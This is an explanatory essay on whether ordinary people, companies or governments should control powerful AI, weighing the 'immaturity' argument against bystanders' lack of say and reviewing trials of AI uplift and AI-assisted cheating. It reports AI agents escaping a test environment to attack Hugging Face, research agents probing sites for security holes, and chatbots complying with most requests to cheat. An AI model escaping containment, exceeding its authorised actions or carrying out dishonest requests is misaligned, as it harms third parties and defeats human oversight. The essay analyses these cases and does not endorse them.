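# Who Should Be Trusted with Powerful AI: Ordinary People, Companies or Governments

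## The two views and the terms of the question

The debate over who should hold powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is about who may use the strongest AI systems, who runs them and who makes the rules. Some people worry that a person might use AI to hurt others, and they doubt that human beings are ready for such a tool. Others worry about a person who is hurt by somebody else's AI and had no say in how it ran. The technology is the same in both cases, and there were examples of each in 2026.

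### AI at the end of 2026

Most people know AI as a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions. An AI agent takes a goal and works toward it through many steps, picking tools, visiting websites, running code and checking the results, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now offers agents called dots on its $20-a-month plan. A dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It checks a connected mailbox or calendar for things the user may have missed, and it browses the web on its own remote computer. It can also buy things, but the user has to confirm each payment. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

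That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* covers all brands of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It estimates that early in the year, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North had used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft based these estimates on adjusted data from its own software, and the shares have probably risen since.

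Far fewer people build AI than use it. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. (A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT.) The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies do not release everything they make, so the most capable AI may be one the public cannot try.

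### A hacker and an escape

On September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing and cost about $50 in AI usage. Snorre Fagerland of the cybersecurity company NorForge could watch the attacks because the hacker had left the controlling software exposed on the internet. Reuters, whose account appeared in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), could not establish how much data the agents took, and Deere reported no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information.

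In the other case, which involved no hacker, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models it was testing in an isolated environment had escaped, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had not released one of the two models to the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His complaint describes some 700 agents attacking for about two and a half days, and it cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 occasions come from OpenAI's own reports and are not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

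### The two views

The immaturity argument is that human moral character has not kept pace with the power AI provides, so it is unsafe to give people that power. Philosophers have developed the argument at length, but even the short version is strong, and it does not require most people to be bad. If one user in a million wants to do serious harm, there are a thousand such people among a billion users, and each can now use AI to do something like the work of a hacking crew for $50 a victim.

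The opposing view starts from the bystander, a person affected by an AI system they neither use nor control. Most people will never attack anyone with AI, however capable it becomes, but they are exposed to AI that companies and governments run on terms bystanders did not set and mostly cannot see. Their own good character does not protect them from it. Battelle (2026), in *The Essential Question*, recalls that people at dinners that summer kept asking whether the technology, and the leadership behind it, had slipped out of everyone else's control. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes a circle of excuses in which the companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says the market sets the pace, and both say they could not stop anyway because of the race with China. If that is accurate, bystanders have nowhere to take a complaint.

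One view locates the danger in the user's character, and the other in the helplessness of everyone else. A person can hold both. Deere neither used nor controlled the hacker's agents, so it was a bystander that suffered the very harm the immaturity argument predicts. If moral character is the problem, it is also a problem in the people who run AI companies and governments. Rhodes himself fears both OpenAI's agents breaching government agencies and Houthi rebels in Yemen, who used AI to fake an enemy commander's voice and order a retreat. The disagreement is about remedies. Someone moved mainly by immaturity will want fewer people to have the technology, while someone moved mainly by the bystander's position will object that too few people have a say in it already.

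"User" and "bystander" describe a person's relation to one particular system, so they do not divide the population into two groups. A woman who uses ChatGPT every day is still a bystander to the unreleased model in OpenAI's laboratory. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* lists among the incidents with OpenAI's agents 53 user-provided images that ended up on other sites. Those users had chosen to use AI, but presumably had not chosen to have their images appear elsewhere.

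### Misuse and autonomous harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses AI to cause. Autonomous harm is harm that an AI system causes by acting in a way that nobody directing it intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gathers the scientific evidence for policymakers, similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, in which AI systems fail or operate outside their intended limits, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains. "Malfunction" is broader than "autonomous harm", since it also covers a chatbot that gives misleading information.

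Harm is misuse if someone directing the system intended it, however much of the work the system did autonomously. The hacker's agents worked for hours unsupervised, but the break-ins were misuse because a person wanted them to happen.

An AI agent can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Transluce, an AI research firm, examined agents that were asked ordinary research questions, none of which involved hacking. When the agents couldn't get information the normal way, some tried other ways, a few of which involved probing websites for security holes. One agent, apparently OpenAI's, made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Education Department site. People call this "going rogue", though Outlook India says that no model became conscious or chose to attack a government. OpenAI calls it misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended or authorised. In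 this case, the agent pursued the goal it was given but violated unspoken assumptions about how to reach it.

Someone can be at fault for a harm that nobody intended. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has run into the same problem. Both could be true, and if they are, OpenAI's reply does little to excuse the harm to Hugging Face.

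Some harm fits neither term. A family living next to a new data centre, a building full of computers that run AI, may suffer from it as bystanders, even though no one meant them harm and every machine inside does what its owner wants. Electricity demand from data centres rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to International Energy Agency figures that Daly quotes.

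### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI tend to mix three questions: whether people can use it safely, whether those who now control it deserve trust, and who has the right to decide. Experiments and crime records can help answer the first, which is about how people behave. The second requires examining the records of particular companies and governments, and what they would lose by breaking a promise. Experiments can't settle the third because it is a question of authority.

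If trials showed that ordinary people handle AI badly, that would not make OpenAI or a defence ministry any better at handling it. Nor would a spotless record by itself give a company the right to decide. A skilled surgeon still needs the patient's consent, and neighbours may have a claim to be heard about a data centre however careful its owner is. Daly makes this claim for residents and for teachers deciding whether a tool belongs in the classroom, but grants that the people who build AI also have good reason to weigh in. If citizens do have the right to decide, they might use it to bar themselves from using the strongest models.

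In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, written for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, Worstall argues that AI should be in private hands, though he is critical of the owners. He reasons that greed is eventually satisfied, whereas people who want to rule others never stop. This premise is shaky, because the *Guardian* passage he is answering warns that AI could give private firms the upper hand over governments, and their owners would then be ruling others too. Still, he can consistently prefer companies to the state while trusting neither.

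### Forms of control

Personal access means that individuals can use or hold powerful AI themselves. Kitchen knives work like this. Anyone can buy one without saying what it is for, and the law deals with misuse afterwards. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and run. A ChatGPT account gives a weaker form of personal access, since OpenAI can close the account.

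Under private control, the companies that build AI decide how to develop it and who may use it. Their role is like that of a pharmacist, who keeps the stock behind the counter and can refuse a sale. Anthropic, for example, blocked scientists from using its model Claude in work that could have led to biological weapons, as Rhodes mentions. The comparison is slightly generous to the companies, because a pharmacist needs a licence and fills prescriptions that someone else wrote.

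Government control means that the state directs or operates AI, or can give orders to its developers. Public ownership means that the public, through a state body or fund, owns all or part of the AI companies or systems, as a town may own its water utility. Either can exist without the other, though people often treat them as one thing. A public fund could own a tenth of an AI company and have no influence on its work, and a government could give orders to a company in which it owns nothing.

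Oversight is the power of an outside body to inspect, license, block or punish, without running the AI itself. An aviation inspectorate, for example, can ground airliners but does not fly them. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The commitment is therefore private control, even though the president signed it. Bonta's lawsuit is oversight, but after the damage has been done. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, asks for something closer to the aviation model, with mandatory testing of advanced systems and supervisors independent of the companies.

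Real arrangements mix these forms. The pharmacy is a private business under public inspection, and an AI company can be one as well.

### Trust, and how polls measure it

Trust is what people say they feel towards a person or institution, and trustworthiness is whether that trust is deserved. Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cites Meta, the owner of Facebook, as a warning. Around 2018 the company began a series of self-governance initiatives that she thinks served mostly to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that Meta was concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. Anyone reassured by the initiatives gave Meta trust it had not earned. An institution can also lose trust by doing its job well. An inspectorate that grounds a popular airline just before the holidays may be doing its job perfectly and still lose the public's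 goodwill.

Widespread use of AI does not mean that people trust it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the underlying survey report, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

Most evidence about public trust comes from polls. A representative sample matches the whole population in traits such as age and education, often because pollsters gave extra weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The margin of error is how far a result is likely to differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled; by convention, about 95 samples in 100 fall within it. CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 US adults in May with a margin of 2.7 points either way, so a result of 50% means the true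 figure is probably between 47.3% and 52.7%. The margin is wider for subgroups, and more than double for the roughly 415 respondents under 30. It does not account for badly worded questions. Polls can measure whether people trust an AI company, but judging whether the company deserves that trust requires evidence about the company itself.

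## The argument that humanity is too immature for powerful AI

People made the immaturity argument about nuclear weapons and engineered viruses before they made it about AI. It has two versions. One concerns the average person, whose moral instincts suit life in a small group but may not suit modern technology. The other concerns the rare person who wants to kill on a huge scale, and it can hold even if everyone else is morally good. People can easily confuse the two, but improving the average person's character might do nothing to stop the rare killer.

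### Average character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the case about average character in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Andersson (2014), in *Moral enhancement won't work*, quotes their central claim, which is that human nature does not equip people for the moral problems of modern life and that liberal democracy cannot make up the difference. A year before the book, Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, had given the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

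1. Human morality evolved in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools whose effects were local and immediate.
2. People now live in huge societies, and technology lets one person harm strangers across the world or people not yet born.
3. Harming is easier than helping to the same extent.
4. Since ancient times, moral character has improved far less than technology.
5. So people cannot safely handle the most powerful technology unless their character improves.

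They count AI among the technologies that could give perhaps millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth this century. They even speculate that technological progress became bad on balance around the middle of the last century, when it first provided this power, and will stay bad as long as people cannot handle it responsibly.

Premise 1 describes familiar human tendencies. According to *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, people care more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers, and they lean towards nepotism and xenophobia. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu suggest that morality evolved to help small cooperative groups compete for resources. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, but the argument doesn't need it as long as people do have these biases.

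Premise 3 has met more resistance. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls it totally implausible. He cites vaccines, which can go on saving lives year after year, and Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that a rescuer has to be present when someone is in danger, while anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years of work in every country, and releasing a modified strain at the major airports would take far less work. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand but falls when someone removes one.

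They have the stronger argument here, at least about killing. How far it applies to AI depends on the field. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a germ spreads by itself while defenders have to detect it and then organise treatment for enormous numbers of people. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up in computer security.

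Premise 4 is the weakest. Persson and Savulescu themselves cite Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed as large a share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million. That twentyfold improvement happened without anyone altering human biology. They answer that weapons have become so powerful that one outbreak of violence could now end everything. That is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that conduct can improve a great deal, and their complaint becomes that it has improved too slowly.

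Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher, made a related complaint in 1951, which Pope Leo XIV quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) of May 2026: "Contemporary man has not been trained to use power well." If Guardini is right, better training might solve the problem. Persson and Savulescu doubt that teaching is enough, because people who know what is right often fail to do it. They want research into moral bioenhancement, their term for using drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

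Neither biological methods nor education seems likely to make humanity mature enough before powerful AI arrives. Persson and Savulescu admit that the biological methods are not imminent and may well come too late, and education would take a generation. Until then, anyone who accepts the argument's premises can only restrict who holds the technology.

### The rare exception

On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which Lord Rutherford dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one with only a piece of glass, a metal object and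 a battery.

In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans physics, the expelled students try to guess the reason, and some guess correctly. Confiscating glass doesn't work either, because it is everywhere. Eventually cities start to blow up, some of them destroyed by extortionists or people who just want to see what happens. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, and he thinks any large population contains some.

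A technology can be harder to use than that and still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would survive it. If the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that such a technology won't arrive, though he does not claim that it certainly will. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world in this direction.

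Amodei fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a virologist without the virologist's reasons to behave. A person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and such people rarely want to kill millions of strangers. There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious germ, which Amodei says was beyond their ability.

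With Bostrom's residual added, the argument becomes:

1. In any large population, a few people want to kill on a huge scale.
2. Most of them lack the skill to do it.
3. Those who have the skill almost never have the wish.
4. Powerful AI can supply the skill to anyone with access to it.
5. So with enough users, somebody will eventually do it, however decent the rest are.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. However, a randomised laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from models of about that date. By January 2026 Amodei believed that, without safeguards, models were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.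 He has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful and that Anthropic guards it well. But acting on his view also costs Anthropic money, since its filters against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models.

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, one he has rarely heard, is that people may not use the ability. A germ might infect its maker and is hard to aim at particular victims, and months of careful work would try the patience of most disturbed individuals. He replies that motives change, that the September 11 hijackers were patient enough, and that it only has to happen once.

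The reply is more convincing about terrorists than about loners. Someone who never finishes anything might also fail to complete an attack, but AI agents can make up for a lack of patience as well as a lack of knowledge. The hacker who attacked Deere typed only brief instructions, and the agents did the tedious work. Biology still involves physical lab work, which probably gives some protection for now.

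### The arithmetic of rare misuse

A short calculation shows how little the rare exception depends on everyone else. All the numbers in it are invented. Let N be the number of people with access to a powerful AI, p the share of them who are willing to commit mass murder, and q the chance that the AI supplies what a willing person lacks. The chance that any one user causes a disaster is then p times q, and the chance that he or she does not is 1 − pq. If users act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is 1 − pq multiplied by itself N times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one disaster:

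1 − (1 − pq)^N

If 1 in 10 million people is willing, a billion users include 100 willing people. If q, the chance that each of them gets what they need, is 1%, then on average one succeeds, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The other 999,999,900 people don't affect the result, which would still be 63% if they all became twice as kind and the hundred stayed the same.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one disaster |
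|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Everyone except the willing becomes kinder | 63% |
| The willing share halves, to 1 in 20 million | 39% |
| Safeguards cut q from 1% to 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Only 10 million people, chosen at random, have access | 1% |

The 63% figure rests on the strong assumption that safeguards fail independently for each person. They may fail for everyone at once, for instance when somebody publishes a way around them or strips them out of an open-weight model. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that they fail for all 100 willing people and a 99% chance that they hold against all of them. The average number of disasters is still one, but the chance of any disaster is 1% instead of 63%, and if the safeguards did fail, there would be 100 disasters together.

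In the table, halving the number of willing people looks worthwhile, but Bostrom thinks it would more plausibly cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. Devastating civilisation might take thousands of willing people or only one. His figures follow if the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the willing population reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of the shorter range and 5% of the longer one.

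### Rulers and executives are human too

If evolution left people partial to their own group, then government ministers and company directors are partial too. Anyone who wants to take AI away from the public on these grounds has to explain why the people who would control it instead are any better. They might be better than average because of careful vetting, or worse because of ambition.

Amodei says that the use of AI to seize or wield power probably deserves substantially more worry than attacks by individuals and small groups. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of dangerous actors, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are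 willing to be. An autocrat with AI could do without them. The decency of ordinary people has therefore helped restrain rulers, which is in tension with the claim that average character is the problem.

A second calculation, also with invented numbers, compares the billion users with ten people who control the strongest systems. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of abusing that control disastrously, each is 50 million times as likely to cause a disaster as the average user. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, compared with 63% for the billion users.

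The disasters may differ in size, though. Suppose a lone attacker kills 100,000 people and a controller who goes bad kills a million. The billion users, who cause one disaster on average, would then cause 100,000 expected deaths, and the ten controllers, who cause half a disaster on average, would cause 500,000. But if a lone attacker could kill millions, as Amodei thinks a biological attack could, the users would cause more deaths than the controllers. Without real estimates of these quantities, we can't conclude from humanity's immaturity that a few powerful holders are safer than many weak ones.

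Improving character is also more practical with ten people than with a billion. Halving each person's chance of causing a disaster helps about as much in either case, but a court or parliament can watch ten people and remove the bad ones, which nobody can do with a billion. Bostrom similarly sees little hope of changing enough minds in the apocalyptic residual, but thinks it could help a lot if even a few powerful states became more peaceable.

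The ten need not be malicious, either, since a few powerful actors of average character could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would launch one. It becomes alarming when ordinary motives, such as the fear that the other side will strike first, push them towards launching.

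Bostrom's remedy for the rare would-be mass murderer would give more power to those who already have it. He argues that a state would need to watch everyone to stop every such person in time. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He offers this as an illustration and makes no overall judgement about whether to build it. He grants that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end permanently if a pernicious ideology captured a world government. Hanson also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

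### Guardians, poisons and the freedom to fall

Rulers have long justified their rule by calling people immature. Immanuel Kant turned this charge against the rulers in his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* He defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blames it partly on guardians, who keep people in leading strings and then warn them of the danger of walking alone, though he says they would learn to walk after a few falls. He thinks few individuals escape immaturity by themselves, but a whole public almost inevitably will if its rulers leave it free.

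This is a good reply to anyone who would keep AI from people until they prove they can use it well, since people can hardly learn that without using it. It works poorly for the rare exception, because people learn from mistakes only if they survive them, and many would not survive an engineered pandemic. Kant also asks only for the freedom to argue in public. He expects officers to obey orders and citizens to pay taxes while they publish their complaints. That freedom covers writing about AI but not necessarily running it.

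Kant's test for a law, whether a people could impose it on itself, is more useful here. He accepts that a people might place itself under guardianship for a short time, while everyone stays free to criticise the arrangement and look for a better one, but he rejects any agreement that binds later generations to it permanently. A temporary and openly debated limit on the strongest AI could pass that test, but permanently handing the matter to a company or a ministry could not.

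John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic case against paternalism, or restricting people for their own good. Mill argues that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. That principle rules out keeping AI from adults merely because they might rely on it too much, but it allows a law against helping users make weapons.

The hard cases lie in between, and Mill's example of poisons fits them well. Poisons have innocent uses, so a ban would hurt honest buyers. Mill also warns that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He suggests labels instead, and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. An AI company could keep a similar record of people who want help with dangerous biology. But some people in the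 apocalyptic residual don't mind getting caught, so a register wouldn't deter them.

Mill is awkward to cite in support for another reason. He thought that liberty was only for people mature enough to improve through free discussion, and that despotism was legitimate for ruling "barbarians" if it improved them. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which both governed much of India and decided who there counted as mature.

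Harris objects to the biological cure. Quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", he argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that a good person who cannot bring himself to do something vile is no less free than a bad one, and that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides which motives to strengthen. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* adds that the treatment would have to cover a whole society to work as promised, and that attempting it could damage equal relations between citizens even if it failed.

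Harris has a better objection, which starts from Persson and Savulescu's own premise that a very few malicious people are enough for a catastrophe. They expect enhancement to reduce malice, but that would still leave some malicious people. A treatment that made nearly everyone kinder but missed the hundred malicious people would leave the risk at 63%. Harris adds that many disasters need no malice, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. He would rather speed up science and education, which he regards as the best defence against all of these threats. Persson and Savulescu see no reason to choose, and want faster science with some of it aimed at improving character.

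### Character or institutions

Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, yet hardly any of them kill on purpose. Persson and Savulescu mention this themselves and point to the laws and security measures that discourage it. But their point provides most of the argument that institutions matter more than character, since people with ordinary morals can be quite safe to trust under good institutions. Harris makes a similar point about racism, which he thinks education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced without genetic changes.

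The obvious reply is that the people who run institutions have ordinary morals too. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes the fear in *Unfit for the Future* that democracy, as it stands, is more likely to end history by failing than to protect it. Nuclear weapons give some support to both sides. Only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group ever has. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties. But decades of negotiation have produced only limited disarmament, even though everyone accepted the danger was real.

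Amodei gives a more recent example. Companies that make genetic material to order could screen orders for parts of dangerous germs, but no US federal law required this when he wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. The remedy is an ordinary regulation that requires no change in human nature. Lawmakers had not passed one, which is the kind of short-sightedness Persson and Savulescu criticize. The filters on AI models have the same weakness, because a company can save money by removing them while everyone shares the risk.

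In their later article, Persson and Savulescu say they always meant bioenhancement to work alongside cultural and social measures, not as a single cure. So the disagreement is partly about emphasis, and the institutional side has the stronger case about the rare person who is willing to do harm. Of the three quantities in the formula, a law or a company can directly change how many people have access and how much the AI helps them. Only the share of people willing to do harm depends on character, and that share is a hundred people in a billion. The average person's character matters mainly because it delays good rules.

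### An encyclical that holds both views

After the line from Guardini, Leo XIV cites Pope Paul VI's 1970 warning that scientific and economic progress will in the long run turn against humanity unless moral and social progress comes with it. This warning is close to premise 4. In the next paragraph, Leo turns to the concentration of power. He writes that large companies often control data and computing power that states do not, and that power held by a few tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. Near the start of the letter, he describes most people as watching from afar and hoping for the best while others compete over the future of technology.

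The two worries are compatible because he does not think only the public is immature. He tells developers that they bear a particular ethical responsibility, and he rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He does not think making AI more moral is enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. His model is the biblical Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. He wants robust law, independent oversight and informed users, and sometimes a slower pace.

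Leo also calls for universal access to the technologies and to the education needed to use them, which is harder to reconcile with the rare exception. Education might improve the average user, and might even win over some of the hundred. But universal access makes N as large as possible, so somebody has to keep q very small. That will probably be a company or a state with a lot of control over what everyone else may ask an AI to do.

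## What ordinary people do when they are given AI

Researchers can test parts of the immaturity argument by watching what people do with AI. The fear that AI will help a rare mass murderer depends on it giving unskilled people abilities they would otherwise lack, and a laboratory trial can test that with participants who mean no harm. The complaint about the average person's character is easier to study, because many ordinary people will cheat a little in experiments where researchers can measure it.

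### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Everyone had equipment and materials and knew the goal of each task, but had to work out the method alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff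 who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people finished a core set of biology tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter to multiplying them by about 2.6.

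Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

The other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei's estimate was a doubling or tripling. The interval includes a doubling but not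 a tripling, though he may have been measuring different things.

Some of the findings may explain why the help was so modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video shows what to do with your hands. The models also got specifics wrong on some tasks, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

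All of this reveals little about the models of late 2026. The participants used systems from the middle of 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They sent about 23 prompts a day and did the rest themselves, whereas agents like those that attacked Deere can work for hours from a short instruction. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will get better at using AI and developers will connect it to tools that automate laboratory work.

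In other respects the trial was easier than real life, because an attacker would also have to find premises and materials and combine separate tasks into one project. The participants were paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial offers evidence about how much AI helps someone willing to misuse it, but can't measure how many such people there are. The low completion rates in both groups suggest that hands-on work was still a real obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. Finding out whether it still is would require a new trial with newer models.

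### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which participants could earn more by lying. They watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

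| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes set of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

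The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so there is no reason to think one group had worse characters than another. In a further experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine, and the percentages among those who did were similar.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" is dictating a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit is only expressing a wish to earn more, which most people consider respectable. The machine works out the lie, and the person can maintain, even to himself, that he never asked for one. A manager who tells the staff to hit the sales target and doesn't want to hear how is using the same excuse. This explanation is incomplete, though, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people had to spell out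 the rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

The 15% figure does not show that 85% of people are cheats. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing it. Some participants may also have seen a middle setting as a sensible compromise. The results did hold when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured how inflated the reports were.

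In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a machine and once for a human helper. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked people to cheat about as often as they asked machines to. The human helpers complied less often than the AI models. Across the die game and a tax game, they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In the tax game, where underreporting income took money from the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%.

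If 100 people asked a helper to cheat as much as possible, human helpers would do it for 25 to 40 of them, and the AI models in the die game would do it for about 95. Cheating would more than double even though the people asking were no less honest than before. Like Amodei's autocrat, a person who cheats on his taxes no longer needs the cooperation of decent people who might refuse.

Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on any of them except GPT-4. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. That is hard to do in general, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The stakes were also only 25 cents, and people might be either more careful or more tempted to cheat on a real tax return.

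### The Grok pictures

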